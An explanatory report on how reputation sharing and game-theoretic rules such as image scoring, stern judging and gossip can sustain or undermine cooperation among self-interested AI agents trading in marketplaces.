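# Reputation sharing among AI agents: when it sustains cooperation and when it corrupts it

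## How can word of mouth make strangers cooperate?

Reputation sharing is the exchange of information about how others have behaved, so that parties who have never met can decide how to treat one another. People do this through gossip, credit files and seller ratings, and AI agents have begun to do it too. An AI agent here is a program in which a large language model reads a situation, decides and acts, often with access to tools or money. In June 2026 the cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a marketplace where such agents hire one another and handle payment themselves (PYMNTS, *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business*, 2026). Ramesh's *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (2026) reports that the agents can also build lasting reputations there without human involvement. Earlier that month Mastercard had opened a service for payments between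 agents (PYMNTS, *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other*, 2026).

Suppose an agent needs a batch of contracts translated, and another agent offers to do the work for a fee in advance. The two have never dealt with each other and probably never will again, so if the translator takes the fee and returns rubbish, the buyer can't punish it by withholding future work. Before paying, though, the buyer can look up how the translator treated earlier clients, and afterwards it can tell later clients what happened. Biologists and economists had studied for decades whether this is enough to keep strangers honest before anyone built a marketplace for such agents. They concluded that it is, but only under many conditions.

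### The donation game

Most of the theory uses a simple model called the donation game. One player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another player, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Paying is cooperation and keeping the money is defection. If c = 1 and b = 5, two players who each help the other once both gain 4, but either would gain 5 by accepting help without giving it. Nowak (2006) explains in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* that, without some other mechanism, defectors earn more than cooperators in any mixed population. The cooperators therefore die out, even though a population of only cooperators would have the highest average payoff.

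Players who meet repeatedly can cooperate through direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped me. According to Nowak, this can sustain cooperation only if the probability of meeting the same partner again exceeds c/b, which is 0.2 in the example. Strangers can cooperate through indirect reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped others. The same threshold then applies to the probability of knowing the other player's reputation, meaning what others believe or have recorded about its past behaviour. Nowak compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency.

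Reputations usually spread through gossip, which in this literature means any report about an absent third party, whether true or false, favorable or unfavorable.

### Who gets to know what the donor did

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) set out the theory for self-interested language-model agents before testing such agents in experiments. In their version of the game, agents meet in random pairs, and each agent alternates between donor and recipient from round to round. No pair meets twice, which rules out direct reciprocity. If the game never ends, this requires an unlimited supply of agents. A payoff in the next round is worth γ times the same payoff now, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It can also be read as the probability that there will be a next round.

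Zhu and colleagues then look for equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. They use a stricter version, subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which this must hold at every point the game could reach. The strictness matters because cooperation here rests on threats, and a threat only works if the agent making it would carry it out.

If the agents know which round is last, the only equilibrium is for every donor to defect, whatever the agents can see. The final donor gains nothing from a good reputation, so it keeps its money. Everyone can foresee this, so a donor in the second-to-last round knows that its choice won't affect the last round, and it defects too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An agent whose operator plans to retire it on a fixed date is in a similar position on its final job.

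If the game has no known end, everything depends on who learns of the act. Zhu and colleagues compare three information structures.

Under private monitoring, only the donor and the recipient see what the donor did. They never meet again and nobody else finds out, so the donor's future is the same whether or not it helps. Since helping only reduces the donor's payoff by c, all agents defect.

Under perfect public monitoring, everyone sees every act. Now let all agents follow a harsh rule that game theorists call the grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after the first defection defect forever. A donor who pays can look forward to a stream of alternating costs and benefits, −c now, then γb, then −γ²c and so on, which adds up to

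(γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

A donor who defects gets zero from then on, so cooperation holds up if γ ≥ c/b. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, continuing to cooperate is worth about 18.4, while defecting is worth zero.

The third structure most resembles an agent marketplace. Only the two parties see the act, but the recipient tells everyone about it. If recipients report truthfully and donors refuse to help anyone who has ever been reported for defecting, donors face the same payoffs as before, so cooperation can be sustained without other witnesses under the same condition, γ ≥ c/b.

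This last proof has a problem. Recipients report only the act itself, so a donor who refuses to help a known defector is also recorded as a defector and loses all future help. By the figures above, that donor would do better to help the defector and keep a clean record worth 18.4 than to refuse and get nothing. A self-interested agent would therefore not carry out the threatened punishment that sustains cooperation. The result does hold under a better assessment rule (the rule that turns an observed act into a good or bad reputation), one that excuses a refusal when the recipient deserved it.

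### Could strangers manage without talking?

The private-monitoring result depends on the effects of a donor's act never reaching the donor, but in a closed population they might. Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) built models in which players see only what their own partners do and still cooperate, because anyone who meets a defector starts to defect against everybody. Defection spreads from player to player until it reaches the one who started it, and fear of this keeps everyone cooperating.

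Collective punishment is fragile. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *Communication and Community Enforcement*, add a small, realistic chance that any given player is a bad type who never cooperates. A large population will almost surely include a few of these players, and they set off the collective punishment whatever the others do. The players therefore have to punish individuals instead, which requires knowing who did what. Without talk, they can pass this on only through their own choices to cooperate or defect, which carry one bit of information per meeting. Keeping track of N players this way takes a number of rounds proportional to N. If partners can talk when they meet, information about everyone spreads in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of N.

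Suppose there are 10,000 agents with γ = 0.999, who in effect care about their next thousand or so meetings. News needs on the order of 10,000 rounds to spread through actions alone, which is too late to deter anyone, but only on the order of ten to spread through talk. These figures are only illustrative, because the theorems concern limits as populations grow and players become more patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in large populations where any two players seldom meet, payoffs without talk fall to the level of mutual defection, and that talk makes cooperation possible again. Messages must be able to carry a good or bad mark for a sizeable share of the population, something like a shared blacklist. A public registry of agents can hold such a list in one place.

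### How accurate must the reports be?

The model so far assumes that all reports are true. Real reports will sometimes miss a defection or blame an agent that did nothing wrong. A small extension of the model illustrates how much of this error cooperation can tolerate, though the extension is not a result from Zhu and colleagues.

Let roles alternate as before, and let donors help exactly those recipients whose latest report was good. Refusing a recipient with a bad report carries no blame. Let p be the chance that a defector gets a bad report, and f the chance that a cooperator gets one. Now consider a donor facing a recipient in good standing:

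- If it cooperates, it pays c now, and in the next round it receives b with probability 1 − f.
- If it defects, it pays nothing now, and in the next round it receives b with probability 1 − p.

After that its next act as donor brings a fresh report, so the comparison stops there. Cooperation pays when −c + γb(1 − f) is at least γb(1 − p), which simplifies to

γ·b·(p − f) ≥ c.

With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9 as before, p = 0.9 and f = 0.1 make the left side 3.6, well above the cost of 1, so a sensible agent cooperates. If p = 0.5 and f = 0.4, the left side falls to 0.45 and the agent does better by defecting. The agent breaks even when p exceeds f by about 0.22.

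The incentive to cooperate depends only on the gap between p and f, so missed defections and slander weaken it equally. A registry that never slanders anyone but misses four defections in five (p = 0.2, f = 0) yields 0.9, just short of the cost, and so does one that catches every defector but slanders four cooperators in five (p = 1, f = 0.8). Slander also denies cooperators help they had earned.

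Published models reach the same result in a different way. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, study very large populations in which everyone shares the same opinion of each player. Helping is the best choice there if the increase it brings in the chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the long-run value of a good reputation, exceeds c. In the notation above, the increase is p − f, and for simple rules the value is exactly b. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment*, studied the case where mistakes are equally likely in both directions. If a share μ of reputations is wrong, p − f equals 1 − 2μ, which they call the social resolution, and cooperation is stable if this exceeds c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, cooperation is stable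 if fewer than 40% of reputations are wrong.

That sounds very forgiving, but it depends heavily on the generous ratio of 5 to 1 and on the assumption that one good report clears a bad record. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, reach a much less forgiving result under different assumptions. In their model, strangers see only whether each other's past joint projects succeeded or failed, and a project can fail even when both partners did their part. If honest projects succeed eight times in nine, the community cannot sustain cooperation when cheating a cooperative partner brings a bonus of at least half the normal payoff. This result excludes equilibria in which two partners settle for an outcome that is worse for both than another one open to them. Bad luck and temptation also erode cooperation faster in a large community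 than in a fixed partnership, because in a community the punishment spreads to innocent players. They conclude that communities have the advantage in low-stakes dealings, which suggests that a marketplace of strangers suits micropayments better than large contracts.

### Cooperation is possible, not assured

The conditions so far describe when cooperation *can* last, but they don't guarantee that it will begin, because universal defection is always an equilibrium too. If nobody acts on reputations, a good one brings no benefit, and a single agent that starts helping loses c each time. Zhu and colleagues note that gossip doesn't change this if donors ignore it or if all recipients send untruthful messages. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked all 64 ways of judging a donor by its act and the recipient's standing, and found unconditional defection stable under every one.

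Agents that learn by trial and error may not learn to cooperate, even when cooperation would benefit them. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. The reward for a good deed arrives late and through other agents. Someone reports the act, the report changes third parties' opinions, and some of them later treat the agent better. Standard learning algorithms, which work from sampled rewards, struggle to connect the act to this later reward. In tests where the right act depended on the partner, they settled on treating every partner the same way, which can mean mutual defection. Lin and colleagues' own method explicitly traces how an act leads to later rewards, and it reached 99% of the full-cooperation benchmark. However, the agent using it joined a population that already followed a cooperative norm, which is easier than establishing one.

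A population can also lose cooperation after reaching it. The rule for judging acts may be poor, such as one that gives donors a bad reputation for refusing to help a cheat. Observers may disagree. When Ohtsuki and colleagues gave each simulated player a private list of reputations, individual errors could destroy cooperation unless the players compared opinions often enough. Recipients may lie in their reports, since in Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium they earn the same either way. Agents may also alter their own records. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2025) proves that where players can add or remove entries, those with long enough lives ahead of them almost never cooperate. An operator may pose as many satisfied clients, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Ostracism, the withdrawal of help that makes a bad report matter, works just as well against an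 honest agent that a group of rivals has agreed to shut out.

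## What should count as good or bad behaviour?

The simplest assessment rule, which Nowak and Sigmund (1998) called image scoring, counts helping as good and refusing as bad, whoever the recipient is. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, each player has a public score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when it refuses. Each player helps anyone whose score is at least its own threshold, k. Players with a very low k help everybody, those with a very high k help nobody, and those in between, called discriminators, help only players with a good enough score.

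Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with random thresholds, where helping had a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.1. More successful strategies left more offspring. Players had only 2.5 interactions per generation on average, so they almost never met the same partner twice. After 166 generations every player had a threshold of zero, so they all helped anyone whose score wasn't negative.

When Nowak and Sigmund added rare mutations, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. Discriminators drove out the defectors. Players who helped everyone then did just as well as discriminators, and their numbers could grow by chance. Defectors then returned to exploit them. Nowak and Sigmund also noticed that a discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer lowers its own score, and later work showed that this is a serious problem.

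### Why refusing a cheat doesn't pay

This is the same flaw that undermined punishment when recipients reported only the act itself. It remains even if reputation depends only on an agent's latest act as donor. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9 as before, a donor that refuses to help a cheat saves 1 but loses help worth 4.5 in the next round, so donors do better to help cheats too. Nobody then has a reason to earn a good reputation, and cooperation breaks down.

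No choice of b and c repairs this. Let Δ_good be the amount by which helping a good recipient, rather than refusing, raises the donor's chance of a good reputation, and let Δ_bad be the same amount for a bad recipient. When the judgement doesn't depend on the donor's own past, the theorem of Glynatsi and colleagues says that a population of discriminators is stable only if

b·Δ_good > c and b·Δ_bad < c.

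The first condition makes it worthwhile to help the good, and the second makes it worthwhile to refuse the bad. Under image scoring, Δ_good and Δ_bad are the same number, so the two conditions can't both hold. At best, helping and refusing are equally beneficial whoever the recipient is, which happens in the example if observers randomly overlook 80% of refusals. An agent then neither gains nor loses by abandoning discrimination.

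Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A Tale of Two Defectors* that, because of this weakness, image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once players sometimes err. A discriminator that fails to help by accident gets a bad score. Other discriminators then refuse to help it, which damages their own scores, and still others refuse to help them. Unconditional helpers stay out of these chains and earn more, so they displace the discriminators, and defectors can then spread. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) had already criticised image scoring on similar grounds.

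Some approaches avoid the problem while keeping the simple score. Nowak and Sigmund tried strategies in which a donor with a low score helps anyone to raise it. Players then cooperated in 70% of interactions when all scores were visible, though unconditional defection was the most common single strategy.

A more promising way is to let agents choose their partners. The models above assign each donor a recipient, so a donor can avoid a cheat only by visibly refusing it. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* (Roberts, 2015) models donors who can help anyone in their group or nobody. Image scoring produced almost maximal cooperation in this model, but cycles of cooperation and defection when pairing was random. Clients in an agent marketplace also choose whom to hire, so they can avoid a badly rated agent without leaving a refusal on their own record.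 The problem returns when a platform assigns the work or counts declined requests against an agent.

### Judging the refusal by its target

Where donors can't choose their recipients, judgements of a donor have to take account of the recipient's reputation. Sugden (1986) proposed a rule called standing, under which refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't damage the refuser's own standing. Panchanathan and Boyd found that standing, unlike image scoring, stays stable when players make mistakes, though it requires information about intent as well as actions.

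The table compares image scoring with three rules that also consider the recipient. It gives the donor's new reputation in each case.

| Rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
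| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

The four rules differ only in how they judge actions toward bad recipients, and the table covers every possible combination. Under simple standing, an agent can either help or refuse a bad recipient and keep a good reputation. Stern judging requires the refusal, so an agent that helps a bad recipient gets a bad reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that this rule emerged in an evolutionary model with selection among groups as well as individuals. They attributed its success to its simplicity: no case is ambiguous, and forgiveness is as prompt as punishment.

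Simple standing, stern judging and shunning all satisfy the two stability conditions. Under shunning, a donor facing a cheat gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so it is better off not helping. But shunning has a defect that appears when a bad reputation starts to spread.

### One defection, three agents

Suppose agents A, B and C all have good reputations, and all normally help the good and refuse the bad. A then cheats a good recipient and gets a bad reputation under every rule. Next B gets a chance to help A, and later C gets a chance to help B.

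- **Image scoring:** B refuses A and gets a bad reputation. C therefore refuses B and gets one too. B could have avoided this only by helping the cheat.
- **Stern judging:** B refuses A and keeps its good reputation, so C helps B and keeps its own. Only A is in bad standing, and A can recover by helping a good recipient.
- **Shunning:** B refuses A and gets a bad reputation, and then the same happens to C. B could not have escaped by helping A either.

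Simple standing gives the same result as stern judging here, except that B could also have helped A without harm.

Under image scoring and shunning, discriminating donors take on the reputation of whoever they meet, including any mistakes in it. If mistakes are equally likely in both directions, the share of good players in Glynatsi and colleagues' equation settles at exactly one half under both rules, however rare the mistakes are, so donors refuse half of all recipients. By contrast, simple standing and stern judging keep 99% of players in good standing when the mistake rate is 1%.

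The decay is slow enough that a short trial could easily miss it. If everyone starts out good and 1% of judgements are wrong, then under the same equation a quarter of the population is in bad standing after each player has acted as donor about 35 times. If mistakes only ever turn good reputations bad, the good share eventually falls to zero.

### The leading eight

Assessment rules can also take account of the donor's own earlier reputation. For example, an agent already in bad standing might get no credit for refusing to help a cheat. Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004, 2006) searched all rules of this kind. Each rule covers eight situations (a good or bad donor helps or refuses a good or bad recipient), so there are 256 possible rules. Donors also need one of 16 policies for when to help, which gives 4,096 combinations of rule and policy. Eight of these combinations, known as the leading eight, keep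 almost everyone cooperating when errors are rare and are stable whenever b exceeds c.

"Stable" here means only that when everyone in a very large population follows the same policy, a rare newcomer with any of the 15 other policies earns strictly less. Everyone, including the newcomer, uses the same assessment rule and holds the same opinion of each player. The test therefore doesn't cover newcomers who judge by a different rule, or several kinds of newcomer arriving together.

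As Glynatsi and colleagues summarise them, the leading eight have four principles in common:

- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Donors who refuse good recipients become bad.
- Good donors may refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Bad donors become good again by helping good recipients.

That leaves three cases open: a good donor helps a bad recipient, a bad donor helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor refuses a bad recipient. Each can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules. Simple standing and stern judging are the only two that ignore the donor's own past. Image scoring and shunning both break the third principle because they don't count justified refusal as good. Human behaviour largely fits the four principles, although Glynatsi and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether people accept justified refusals.

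The fourth principle requires an agent with a bad reputation to help a good recipient before its reputation is restored. Sixteen further combinations sustain full cooperation even though a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and still regains its good reputation. Agents therefore lose less by cheating, so these combinations are stable only if b exceeds 2c.

Glaubitz and Fu (2024), in *The Other Side of the Coin*, found that another kind of leniency has a similar drawback. In their model, an interaction can change the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. If a bad agent regains its good name once a good donor has refused to help it, the rule raises cooperation by restoring agents that got a bad reputation by mistake. But it also clears habitual cheats, who never have to help anyone. When half of all reputation changes concern recipients, the lenient rule needs b > 2c, while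 a rule that requires an apology needs little more than b > c.

### How much error the better rules can take

Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed that errors were rare. Glynatsi and colleagues derived exact conditions for errors of any size. They distinguish three kinds: a share μ of judgements come out reversed, a share e of intended help fails, and observers mistake a share d of refusals for help. Simple standing and stern judging are then stable if

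b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − e)(1 − d)].

If each error rate is 10%, the benefit must be at least 1.54 times the cost. If each is 30%, the benefit must be at least 5.1 times the cost, slightly more than the ratio of 5 in the running example. Moderate errors of several kinds can therefore combine to make cooperation fail, even when none would do so alone.

The condition is the same for both rules, which is surprising because stern judging has usually done best among the leading eight in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging does better because players who depart from it lose more on average than those who depart from simple standing, so selection removes them faster.

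A third rule, Staying, tolerates the widest range of errors. *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (Sasaki, Okada and Nakai, 2017) proposed that when the recipient is bad, the donor's reputation should stay the same whatever the donor does. A bad agent therefore can't regain a good reputation merely by refusing to help other bad agents. Its bad reputation lasts longer, which makes a good one more valuable and strengthens the incentive to help. Staying would also be easy to build into a registry, which would ignore how agents treat badly rated recipients. Like all the other rules in the leading eight, it still requires information about which agents are badly rated.

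### The case for simple records

The main objection to standing rules is that they require so much information. To decide whether B was right to refuse A, an observer must know A's reputation at the time. That reputation may depend on whether A was right to refuse someone else, and so on. A central registry could store each agent's current reputation, but agents who only ask around would struggle to reconstruct it.

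*Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) examines how much cooperation can be sustained by records of only an agent's own acts, called first-order records. Many online rating systems resemble these records, because a client rates a seller without knowing how the seller's earlier clients behaved. In the paper's model, both partners act at the same time. Each earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 + g and the cooperator loses l.

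Under a first-order record, an agent earns the same future reward for cooperating with a cheat as for cooperating with an honest partner. If agents are to cooperate only with honest partners, the reason must come from the payoffs in the current meeting. An agent that cooperates gives up an extra gain g if its partner also cooperates, and loses l if its partner defects, so g must be smaller than l. This is often true of joint work, because effort on half a project is wasted if nobody completes the other half.

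Clark and colleagues then study a tolerant rule. Partners cooperate only if both have fewer than K recorded defections, and an agent that reaches K stays in bad standing permanently. If K is too low, accidental defections eventually put almost everyone in bad standing, and if it is too high, agents with clean records can cheat for a long time without consequences. An agent one defection short of K must also be willing to defect against a cheat. But if most of the population is in good standing, a good record is so valuable that the agent would rather cooperate with the cheat than lose it.

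When agents live long and errors are rare, these constraints require the share of agents in good standing to be at least g and at most l/(1 + l). The rule therefore works only if g < l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, the share must be between 50% and about 71%.

In the donation game, helping costs c whatever the partner does. If two agents each play donor to the other, g and l both equal c/(b − c), which is 0.25 in the running example, while l/(1 + l) is only 0.2. Simple records therefore fail in the game that most of the theory uses. Clark and colleagues regard it as a special borderline case that has hidden how well simple records work elsewhere. Their complaint about the models is fair, but some real dealings do resemble the donation game. For example, a job takes a translator who has already been paid the same effort whatever the client's character.

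First-order records also have to be permanent. *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) shows that they cannot give agents a strict incentive to cooperate if agents can erase them. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that if an entry can depend on what both partners did in a meeting, a society can sustain any behaviour that leaves agents better off than they could guarantee for themselves. A registry would then need to record each party's conduct in each deal, but not the whole history behind their reputations.

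### Gaps in the record

Records can also be incomplete, and the effect depends on what is missing. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) compares two kinds of gap.

First, observers may miss some of an agent's acts, in which case its reputation stays the same. This does not affect the conditions for cooperation, provided that agents stay around long enough and everyone shares the same opinion of each agent. If observers see only one act in ten, each act is a tenth as likely to affect the agent's reputation, but the resulting reputation lasts ten times as long, so the two effects cancel exactly. When observers form separate opinions, missed acts leave them in disagreement, and cooperation declines.

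Second, a donor may be unable to look up a reputation that exists. The probability q that the donor can look it up must then exceed Nowak's threshold of c/b, or 20% in the running example. Full cooperation also requires donors to help recipients whose reputation is unknown, a principle that Kim and Murase compare to "innocent until proven guilty". A marketplace would therefore have to give newcomers a chance, which also helps cheats who return under a new name.

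Gaps of this second kind can make shunning work. Donors who help a recipient of unknown reputation get a good reputation, which interrupts the chain along which bad reputations spread. In Kim and Murase's equations, with 1% of judgements wrong, half the population is in good standing under shunning when every reputation is available, compared with 95% when one in five is unavailable.

### Adding fines

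So far the only penalty has been a refusal to help. Some models add costly punishment, in which the donor gives up α to take β away from a bad recipient, much as a marketplace might pay to investigate a cheat and confiscate its deposit. A recipient in bad standing then loses b + β instead of b. Kim and Murase find that when lookups sometimes fail, cooperation can be stable if q(b + β) exceeds both c and α. With α = 0.5 and β = 4 in the running example, lookups need to succeed only 11% of the time, compared with 20% without punishment.

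Whether fines do more good than harm depends on who is fined. Kim and Murase find them useful when the system tends to let cheats go, either because reputations are unavailable or because observers mistake refusals for help. In those cases cooperation stays high and donors seldom need to fine anyone. When errors put honest agents in bad standing, donors fine them too, and the losses can exceed the total gains from cooperation.

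The danger can be seen in a less generous game, where b = 2, c = 1, the fine is the same, and judgements are equally likely to be wrong in either direction. With refusal as the only penalty, stern judging is stable as long as fewer than 25% of judgements are wrong. If donors also fine bad recipients, the limit rises to about 42%. But once more than about 18% are wrong, the average agent in the fining population earns less than it would if nobody cooperated. Between 18% and 25%, refusal alone would keep cooperation going and leave everyone better off.

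## What happens when agents disagree about who is good?

The rules compared so far assume that reputations are public, meaning everyone holds the same opinion of each agent, even when that opinion is wrong. When agents keep their own notes, reputations are private and may differ from one agent's notes to another's. Two honest agents with the same assessment rule can judge a third agent differently because one of them missed or misread something it did. If the rule considers the recipient's standing, they will then also disagree about whoever deals with the third agent next.

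### From one misreading to a permanent split

Suppose A, B, C and D all use stern judging, under which agents should help good agents and refuse to help bad ones. At first, each considers all four good. C then helps B, but A misreads this as a refusal and now considers C bad. No one makes any further mistakes.

In the first round, A gets a chance to help C and refuses. A considers C bad, so A judges the refusal correct. B, C and D all consider C good, so they think A refused a good recipient and now consider A bad.

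In the second round, B gets a chance to help A and refuses. C and D approve, but A still considers itself good, so it concludes that B is bad. Meanwhile, D helps C. B and C approve, but A considers C bad, so it now considers D bad too.

The four agents hold twelve opinions about one another. Only one was bad at the start, but after two rounds six are, because A thinks the other three are bad and they think A is bad. From then on every act confirms the split, so only another mistake can end it. When B helps D, A sees one bad agent helping another, and when A refuses to help B, the others see a good agent being refused.

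The outcome depends on the order of events and the rule. If C had helped D before A met C, A would have thought well of C again and nothing more would have happened. Under simple standing, any act of help earns a good opinion from every observer, whatever they think of the recipient, so A could have restored its reputation by helping anyone.

### The leading eight with private opinions

*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tests how the leading eight, the rules that do best under public reputations, cope with such disagreements. Schmid's doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information* (2021), reproduces the study as a chapter. In each round of the simulation, a random donor meets a random recipient. Every other player has a 90% chance of learning what the donor did, and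 everyone who learns of it has a 5% chance of mistaking help for refusal or the reverse. These mistakes are independent, and the players never share their observations.

In the first part of the simulations, 90 players kept the same strategy throughout. Thirty used one of the leading eight rules, 30 always helped and 30 always defected. In the second part, 50 players could copy more successful ones, with b = 5 and c = 1 as in the running example. Three of the eight rules have no common name, so the table lists them by number.

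| Rule | Good opinions of fellow users | Good opinions of defectors | Share of time the rule prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 88% | 8% | 30% |
| Consistent standing (L2) | 57% | 10% | 89% |
| Simple standing (L3) | 90% | 31% | under 1% |
| L4 | 87% | 31% | under 1% |
| L5 | 65% | 42% | under 1% |
| Stern judging (L6) | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Staying (L7) | 86% | 5% | 24% |
| Judging (L8) | 0% | 0% | 50%, without cooperation |

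Stern judging did very well when reputations were public, but when agents disagree, its labels end up no better than random. Its users consider half of all agents good, including half of the defectors. Under the judging norm, everyone eventually considers everyone bad.

Simple standing and L4 have a different problem. Their users mostly recognise one another, but they also think well of nearly a third of defectors, because a defector earns a good opinion by refusing to help another defector. This happens more often as defectors become more common. Once defectors had taken over, any other strategy that appeared had less than a one in a thousand chance of displacing them.

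Only consistent standing beat both the defectors and the unconditional helpers. It resembles stern judging, except that when two bad agents meet, the donor should help. Its users had a good opinion of each other only 57% of the time in the mixed population, and the average cooperation rate rarely exceeded 65%. A population that uses consistent standing always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors occur before it has finished. For benefits between 1.5 and 5, a rule that differs from consistent standing in a single judgement could also invade.

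Schmid also looked for ways to reduce disagreement without having the players talk. Forgiveness works well between partners who meet repeatedly, but here it increased disagreement, because observers who occasionally forgave bad acts at random forgave different ones. Finer scores helped, with players keeping a running score for each other and calling someone bad only if the score fell below a threshold. One misread act then seldom changed the verdict, and four of the eight rules kept cooperation high despite considerable noise.

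### Does any rule survive disagreement?

Simulations can test only some strategies and parameter values. Two later papers analyze the problem mathematically, and their results appear to conflict. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) proves that cooperation can be stable when everyone judges privately. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) proves that no cooperative rule is stable when opinions are statistically independent.

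Fujimoto and Ohtsuki consider the 16 rules that judge a donor by its act and the recipient's standing, assuming that all agents are discriminators. They count a rule as stable if a small group using any of the other 15 would do worse. Stern judging is never stable, and only three rules are stable for at least some values of b/c and the error rate: simple standing, shunning (in a narrow range) and the rule that considers everyone bad.

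Stern judging fails because disagreement about a recipient carries over to the donor and grows with each error. Under this rule, an observer approves of a donor exactly when the two agree about the recipient. Suppose a share s of observers considers the recipient good. If the donor helps, a share s approves, and if it refuses, a share 1 − s approves. Opinion about the donor is therefore as divided as opinion about the recipient, even before any misjudgements. If a share μ of judgements is wrong, the distance from an even split shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2μ with each step from recipient to donor. With 5% errors, starting from an agent that everyone agrees about, opinion divides 67 to 33 after ten steps and 56 to 44 after twenty. Simple standing interrupts this process because everyone approves of an act of help except those who misread it.

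In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, everyone watches every act. Observers make their own mistakes, but their opinions are strongly correlated because they judge the same event. In Murase and Hilbe's independent case, by contrast, one randomly chosen player sees each act and tells nobody. Two players' opinions of an agent then rest on different events, and neither player can infer anything about the other's view.

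When agents form their opinions independently, they have no reason to discriminate between recipients they consider good and bad. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to help Bob while Charlie watches. Charlie will judge her by his own opinion of Bob, which she can't infer from hers. Refusing Bob because she considers him bad is therefore no safer than refusing someone at random. If the boost to her reputation is worth more to her than what she gives up by helping, she should help everybody. Otherwise, she should help nobody.

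In Murase and Hilbe's equations, 87.5% of opinions are good under simple standing when 2% of judgements are wrong. Helping raises Alice's chance of being judged good by 0.84, whatever she thinks of the recipient. With b = 5, this is worth 4.2, well above the cost of 1, so unconditional helpers do better than users of the rule. Defectors can then exploit the unconditional helpers once they become common. Under stern judging, half of all opinions are good and helping doesn't change Alice's chance of being judged good, so she should always refuse.

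The two results are therefore compatible, and Murase and Hilbe reproduce the earlier one in their own framework. They measure agreement as the probability that one player considers Bob good, given that another does. When everyone watches the same acts, this probability is about 98% under simple standing with 2% errors, but only 50% under stern judging. Agreement of 98% is enough for stability only if b/c is small. When errors are rare, the ratio must be between about 1 and 2, because above 2 a player does better by helping everyone, which avoids the occasional refusal that others disapprove of. The running example's ratio of 5 is outside this range.

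Fujimoto and Ohtsuki find a higher upper limit, with simple standing still stable at a ratio of 3 when there are 10% errors. This is probably because the unconditional helpers in their model also misjudge others and sometimes refuse to help by mistake, which makes them weaker competitors.

The independent case is more worrying for AI agents. Clients that remember only their own deals and publish nothing come close to it. Murase and Hilbe's proof doesn't quite rule out cooperation there, because it only covers populations where everyone follows the same rule. Earlier studies found that a mix of unconditional helpers and players who use simple standing can hold off defectors, but nobody has shown that such a mix withstands every other strategy.

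### How gossip restores agreement

Agents who disagree about reputations can share their opinions. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much of this sharing is needed. In their model, each player first judges every other player on one randomly chosen interaction. The players then gossip for a period, and the cycle repeats until the average reputations settle. The paper compares two kinds of gossip.

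With peer gossip, each player picks a random peer in every round and adopts that peer's opinion of the agent under discussion. After T rounds in a population of N, the probability that two players disagree has shrunk by a factor of e^(−τ), where τ = T/N. With a single source, one player serves as the authority for everyone. Each of the others adopts the source's opinion with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own. Two players are sure to agree if both consulted the source, which happens with probability Q², so disagreement shrinks by a factor of 1 − Q². The two kinds have the same effect when

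τ = −ln(1 − Q²).

Without gossip, universal defection is the only stable outcome under stern judging, however large b is. With gossip, a population of discriminators can resist both defectors and unconditional helpers if two conditions hold. The ratio r = b/c must exceed the minimum r* that applies under public reputations, and τ must exceed

τ* = ln{ [2 − r / (r − 1/(2(1 − μ)))] · r / (r − r*) },

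where μ is again the share of judgements that are wrong. Murase and Hilbe later showed that discriminators above this threshold also resist players with any other policy for when to help.

With b = 5, c = 1, 2% of judgements wrong and 2% of attempts to help failing, r* is 1.06 and τ* is about 0.12. That much gossip removes only 11% of disagreements. If b falls to 2, τ* rises to about 0.34, and τ* grows without limit as r approaches r*.

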